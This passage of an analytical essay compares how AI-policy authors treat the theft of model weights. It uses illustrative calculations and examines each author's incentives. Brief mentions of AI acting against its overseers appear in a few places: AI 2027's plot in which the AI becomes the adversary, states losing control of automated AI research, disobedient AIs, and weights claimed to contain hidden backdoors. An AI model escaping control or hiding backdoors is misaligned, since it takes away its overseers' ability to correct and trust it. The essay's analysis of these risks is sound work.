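| *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) | Unnamed thieves take weights | No figure | Undated | Little, until it has put the model to use | Relies on early warning and stronger defences | Resilience |
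| Amodei's and Anthropic's essays (2026) | Chinese companies distill models; "threat actors" may take weights | Distillation: already common. Theft: no figure | Now | Stay within months of American models | Seeks laws against distillation | Chip controls, required protection of weights, a slower pace |

### One estimate, three remedies

Writers who agree about the risk of theft can recommend different responses, so their estimates of that risk reveal little about their assumptions by themselves. Aschenbrenner, Zuckerberg, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all doubted that a company could stop a determined state from stealing its models. Aschenbrenner concluded that the government should guard the models, Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that rival powers should deter each other, and Zuckerberg concluded that Meta should publish its weights.

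Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thought Zuckerberg's position absurd. According to TIME, he said Zuckerberg admits that hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg was at least as worried that only a few big companies would have advanced models as he was about China getting them, so he could expect theft and still want to publish. This would be a contradiction if his main aim were to keep models from China.

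An illustrative calculation, which none of these authors uses, shows how much the remedy depends on other assumptions. Suppose America is 18 months ahead of China if nobody steals its best model, and 1.5 months ahead if China does. These leads are the midpoints of ranges in Situational Awareness. Suppose also, without a source, that the chance of theft is 80 per cent if companies handle security and 5 per cent if the state does. The expected lead is then 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.8 months under company security, and 0.95 × 18 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 17.2 months under state security. On these assumptions, state security is worth having unless it delays American research by more than about 12.4 months.

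Under another set of assumptions, state security causes a six-month delay, and guarding the lead well may provoke China into sabotage that wipes it out. China doesn't resort to sabotage under company security because it can steal the models instead.

| Security | Chance of sabotage | Expected American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4.8 months |
| State, no delay | None | 17.2 months |
| State, six-month delay | None | 11.2 months |
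| State, six-month delay | 30% | 7.8 months |
| State, six-month delay | 57% | 4.8 months |
| State, six-month delay | 70% | 3.4 months |

State security brings no benefit once the chance of sabotage reaches about 57 per cent. The chance of theft under company security is held at 80 per cent, so two people who agree on that figure can still want opposite policies if they disagree about how likely sabotage is.

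The chance of being more than six months ahead may be a better measure than an average, because Aschenbrenner wants enough of a lead to pause for six months. That chance is 20 per cent under company security and 95 per cent under state security, even after the delay. By this measure, state security would be worthwhile unless sabotage were at least 79 per cent likely. Neither measure includes the harm that sabotage does if it leads to war, which is much of what worries Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang.

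Publishing the weights does badly by either measure, because it guarantees that China has them. Zuckerberg's remedy therefore shows that he wasn't trying to maximise America's lead in models, which isn't evident from his estimate of theft.

### Can state-proof security arrive in time?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that security against a superpower would take years. Aschenbrenner wants a crash programme anyway, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* they call the necessary measures "ineffective, self-destructive", partly because companies would have to move their remaining staff to an isolated site.

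Suppose the effort causes a six-month delay whether or not engineers finish in time, and unfinished defences work no better than a company's own. With the numbers above, state security is then worth attempting only if the chance of finishing in time is at least 48 per cent. Aschenbrenner's recommendation makes sense if he thinks the chance is higher than that, or if he thinks unfinished defences would still help a good deal. He probably thinks unfinished defences would help, because he wants security to increase in step with Chinese espionage.

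Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang plan for a world in which superpowers can steal AI models. They suggest that companies might announce, truthfully or not, that their weights contain hidden backdoors. A thief would then have to worry that the stolen model could be turned against it, which would make theft less valuable but no harder.

*AI 2027* assumes, more optimistically, that AI will do enough of the security work to shorten it to about twelve months. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, that schedule fails even if everything else in the scenario happens on time.

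### Weights, secrets or chips

Aschenbrenner considers secrets more important than chips. In Situational Awareness, he calls the failure to protect secrets "probably the most likely way" for China to stay competitive. Guarded data centres would protect the weights but not the secrets that researchers know, so his remedy also includes controls that interfere heavily with researchers' lives.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat chips as the priority, expecting a nation's power to depend on how many advanced chips it has. They want governments to track those chips as they track enriched uranium. The chips would report their location and shut down if smuggled across a border. These controls would partly make up for poor protection of weights, because terrorists who stole a model would struggle to run it on a large scale, though they might need only a few copies to get help with a virus.

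The evidence for putting chips first is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from computing power, because models trained with more of it are usually also newer and use better methods. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes about half of the progress since 2020 to better methods.

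*AI 2027* falls between these views. Russian spies in the scenario routinely steal American companies' training methods, but this helps Russia little because it has no serious AGI project. China has one, but too few chips to make full use of a stolen model.

Zuckerberg also relies on chips in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, where he repeats his earlier argument that defenders with more computing power can keep criminals in check. His case for wide access therefore depends on chips staying unequally distributed.

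The view that chips matter most can support deterrence, open release or Amodei's export controls, but it weakens the case for state security, Aschenbrenner's remedy. In the example, if a shortage of chips kept China 12 months behind even after a theft, state security would raise the expected American lead by only 4.5 months, less than the six months lost by adopting it.

### Does a large lead protect or provoke?

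Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree most directly with Aschenbrenner about what a rival does when it can't catch up. In their deterrence paper, they write that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". They consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project, though they give no probability.

The precedent for the proposal is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The proposal calls for similar understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. It is hard to see why anyone would ask a country to leave its most valuable technology exposed unless they believed that fear of a rival's lead is a greater danger than the rival's spies.

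Their argument also requires that state security make sabotage more likely than company security would. If China is equally likely to attack in either case, the risk shrinks both expected leads by the same proportion, and state security still gives the larger one.

*AI 2027* gives some reason to doubt this premise. When DeepCent is only two months behind, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Alexander worries that China might do something drastic, such as strike American data centres, over a gap of just three months. If a lead of two or three months is enough to provoke an attack, leaving the weights poorly guarded adds little safety. Alexander adds that the same fear might, at best, lead to a deal, possibly for a joint international project.

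Delaney argues that a rival able to steal models may not need to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could use this argument too, but their emphasis on chips makes it harder for them to rely on.

### Who the main adversary is

Aschenbrenner treats the Chinese Communist Party as the main adversary. He mentions others, including rogue states, terrorists and AI itself, and he calls security "the first line of defense" against a misaligned system. A developer without an isolated data centre would have nowhere safe to test such a system. But he mainly asks for measures that would stop Chinese intelligence.

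Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI about equally seriously. They think a state that let automated AI research run at full speed would very probably lose control of the AI, whether or not the state had stolen the model. This is why they tolerate some theft between great powers and aim most of their proposed security measures at keeping weights from terrorists.

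Zuckerberg treats whoever has too much power as the adversary. He writes that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, people would fix their own systems and all systems would become safer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had already rejected this reasoning in 2025. Power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for years, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists, and an attacker needs only one flaw the owner has missed. They describe a hands-off strategy that includes publishing the weights of advanced models on the ground that AI favours defenders, and they call this strategy neither credible nor coherent.

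The technology newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds power, when people may not be able to control the systems at all. He does list control among his concerns, but his answer is that no single AI could be good for everybody, because people want incompatible things. That may be true, but it doesn't address AIs that obey nobody. Millions of people with obedient AIs might balance each other, but he gives no reason to expect that millions of disobedient AIs would do the same.

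In *AI 2027*, the adversary turns out to be the AI. The American government believes that terrorists who had the weights of a model called Agent-3-mini would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation, but no terrorist steals them in the story. China's theft matters mainly because it affects how OpenBrain treats its own AI.

### How fast AI improves

An author can expect superintelligence soon without wanting secrecy. In 2026 Zuckerberg expected it within "the next few years", roughly as Aschenbrenner had in 2024, but wanted to distribute it widely. They differ more about what happens once AI can do AI research than about timelines.

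In 2025 Alexander put the best open models one or two years behind the best closed ones, and he expected progress to superintelligence to take about a year. On those figures, when the leading companies passed human level, open models would be only somewhat better than those of 2025 and could do little to restrain whoever controlled the leading system. Zuckerberg's balance of power would require slower progress, or companies that share their best models while the progress is under way.

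He wants companies to share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that engineers can find and repair security flaws early. Someone who expected gradual progress would mainly see the benefit of more time for repairs, while someone who expected a few weeks to decide a war would worry about who guarded the extra copies.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors are less certain of their timeline than its monthly dates suggest. They think the progress that their story fits into 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. If it took ten weeks, a thief held up for three months by limits on outgoing data would get a model that was already obsolete. If it took five years, there would be time to develop the defences that RAND considered missing. The theft at the centre of their plot could therefore be decisive or fairly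 unimportant, depending on where in that range the pace of progress falls.

### Genre, readers and dates

Authors may treat theft as they do for reasons largely unrelated to these assumptions. *AI 2027* is the clearest case, because it recommends nothing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the ending in which AI kills almost everyone, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then wrote a more hopeful one from the same starting point. They say they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending, so the President's refusal to nationalise OpenBrain doesn't show that they oppose nationalisation.

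A story also has to settle questions that its writers consider open, as *AI 2027* did with the toss-up over a second theft.

Aschenbrenner, Zuckerberg and Anthropic also wrote for different readers, and none of them had to cover everything they believed about foreign spies. Aschenbrenner wanted American officials and AI researchers to act, and told them that basically nothing else they did would matter if they failed at security. An author who wanted to alarm them might write that despite private doubts. Zuckerberg's 2026 essay is for the general public and discusses jobs and the towns near data centres before it gets to hackers. Anthropic was asking Congress for laws and money.

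Dates matter particularly for Zuckerberg because his position on publishing weights has shifted. By July 2025 he had become warier of it, although Fortune also quotes him then as wanting to share the benefits of superintelligence "with the world as broadly as possible". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he said Meta would resume releasing some open models now that its superintelligence laboratory was running.

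He expresses a fear of concentrated power in both the 2024 and 2026 essays, but his willingness to publish weights has varied with what the models can do and with Meta's own position. His remedies are therefore more reliable evidence of whom he fears than of how much he thinks a stolen model is worth.

### Employers and investments

Aschenbrenner's investment fund gave him a reason to say that AGI was close, but less reason to recommend security that would slow the companies down and put much of their work under government control. His interests therefore explain his timeline better than they explain his security recommendations.

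Wang ran Scale AI, which Fortune (2024) describes as a defence contractor with Meta among its investors. The company was adapting Meta's Llama model to help the American military plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and bring AI into military command, which would suit such a company. Wang's commercial interest is harder to connect with the paper's treatment of theft. The paper also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist, which could eventually have restricted the open models that Scale was adapting.

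Zuckerberg's 2026 essay closely fits his company's interests. He says most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so power will shift towards institutions if they lead and towards individuals if Meta does. The marketing news site PPC Land found 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay's 6,542 words and no mention of advertising, which pays for Meta's free services. A company that earns its money from advertising loses less than its competitors when good models become cheap.

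Amodei's company sells access to its models, so it loses customers through distillation, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. He would therefore have a reason to make his argument even if he thought a Chinese lead harmless, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

*AI 2027* has ties to MIRI, IAPS, and RAND through its authors. According to their own biographies, Larsen did research at MIRI, Dean was a fellow at IAPS, and Lifland ranks first on the leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. MIRI and IAPS produced two of the main critiques of deterrence by sabotage, and RAND devised the security levels that nearly everyone uses. When these groups agree that company security is poor, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that view separately.

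### When a remedy is good evidence

A remedy reveals an assumption only if an author who didn't hold that assumption would probably have recommended something else. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an author holds an assumption, and 80 per cent of authors who hold it would propose a certain remedy. If only 20 per cent of other authors would propose it, seeing the remedy raises the probability that the author holds the assumption to 80 per cent. If 70 per cent of the others would propose it anyway because of their business, the probability rises only to 53 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show how much a business interest can weaken the inference.

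By this standard, the inference about assumptions is strongest for *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise against shutting a rival superpower out, which is awkward advice to give in Washington and serves no obvious interest of theirs. They also say openly that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack. The inference is nearly as strong for Aschenbrenner's belief that a secure lead brings safety, because his remedy would have little point without it. It is weaker for his short timeline, because his investment fund may give him a financial interest in promoting one.

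Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of theft is also fairly strong evidence that they don't expect AI to transform the world within a year or two, because relying on society to cope with the effects of a theft would be reckless if they did.

The inference is weaker for Zuckerberg, because Meta's interest in cheap and widely available models has been as constant as his fear of concentrated power, and either could explain his recommendations. The evidence is mixed for Amodei, who has put chips first since at least January 2025 and argues for this in detail, but whose position also suits Anthropic. The absence of stolen weights from Anthropic's two scenarios shows almost nothing about the company's assumptions.

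The plot of *AI 2027* is weak evidence of the assumptions behind it, because the choice of how often China steals was a toss-up. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Altman's essay both leave theft out. The omission is stronger evidence of assumptions in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument a theft would hardly change, than in Altman's essay, since he had a product to sell and may have left theft out for that reason.
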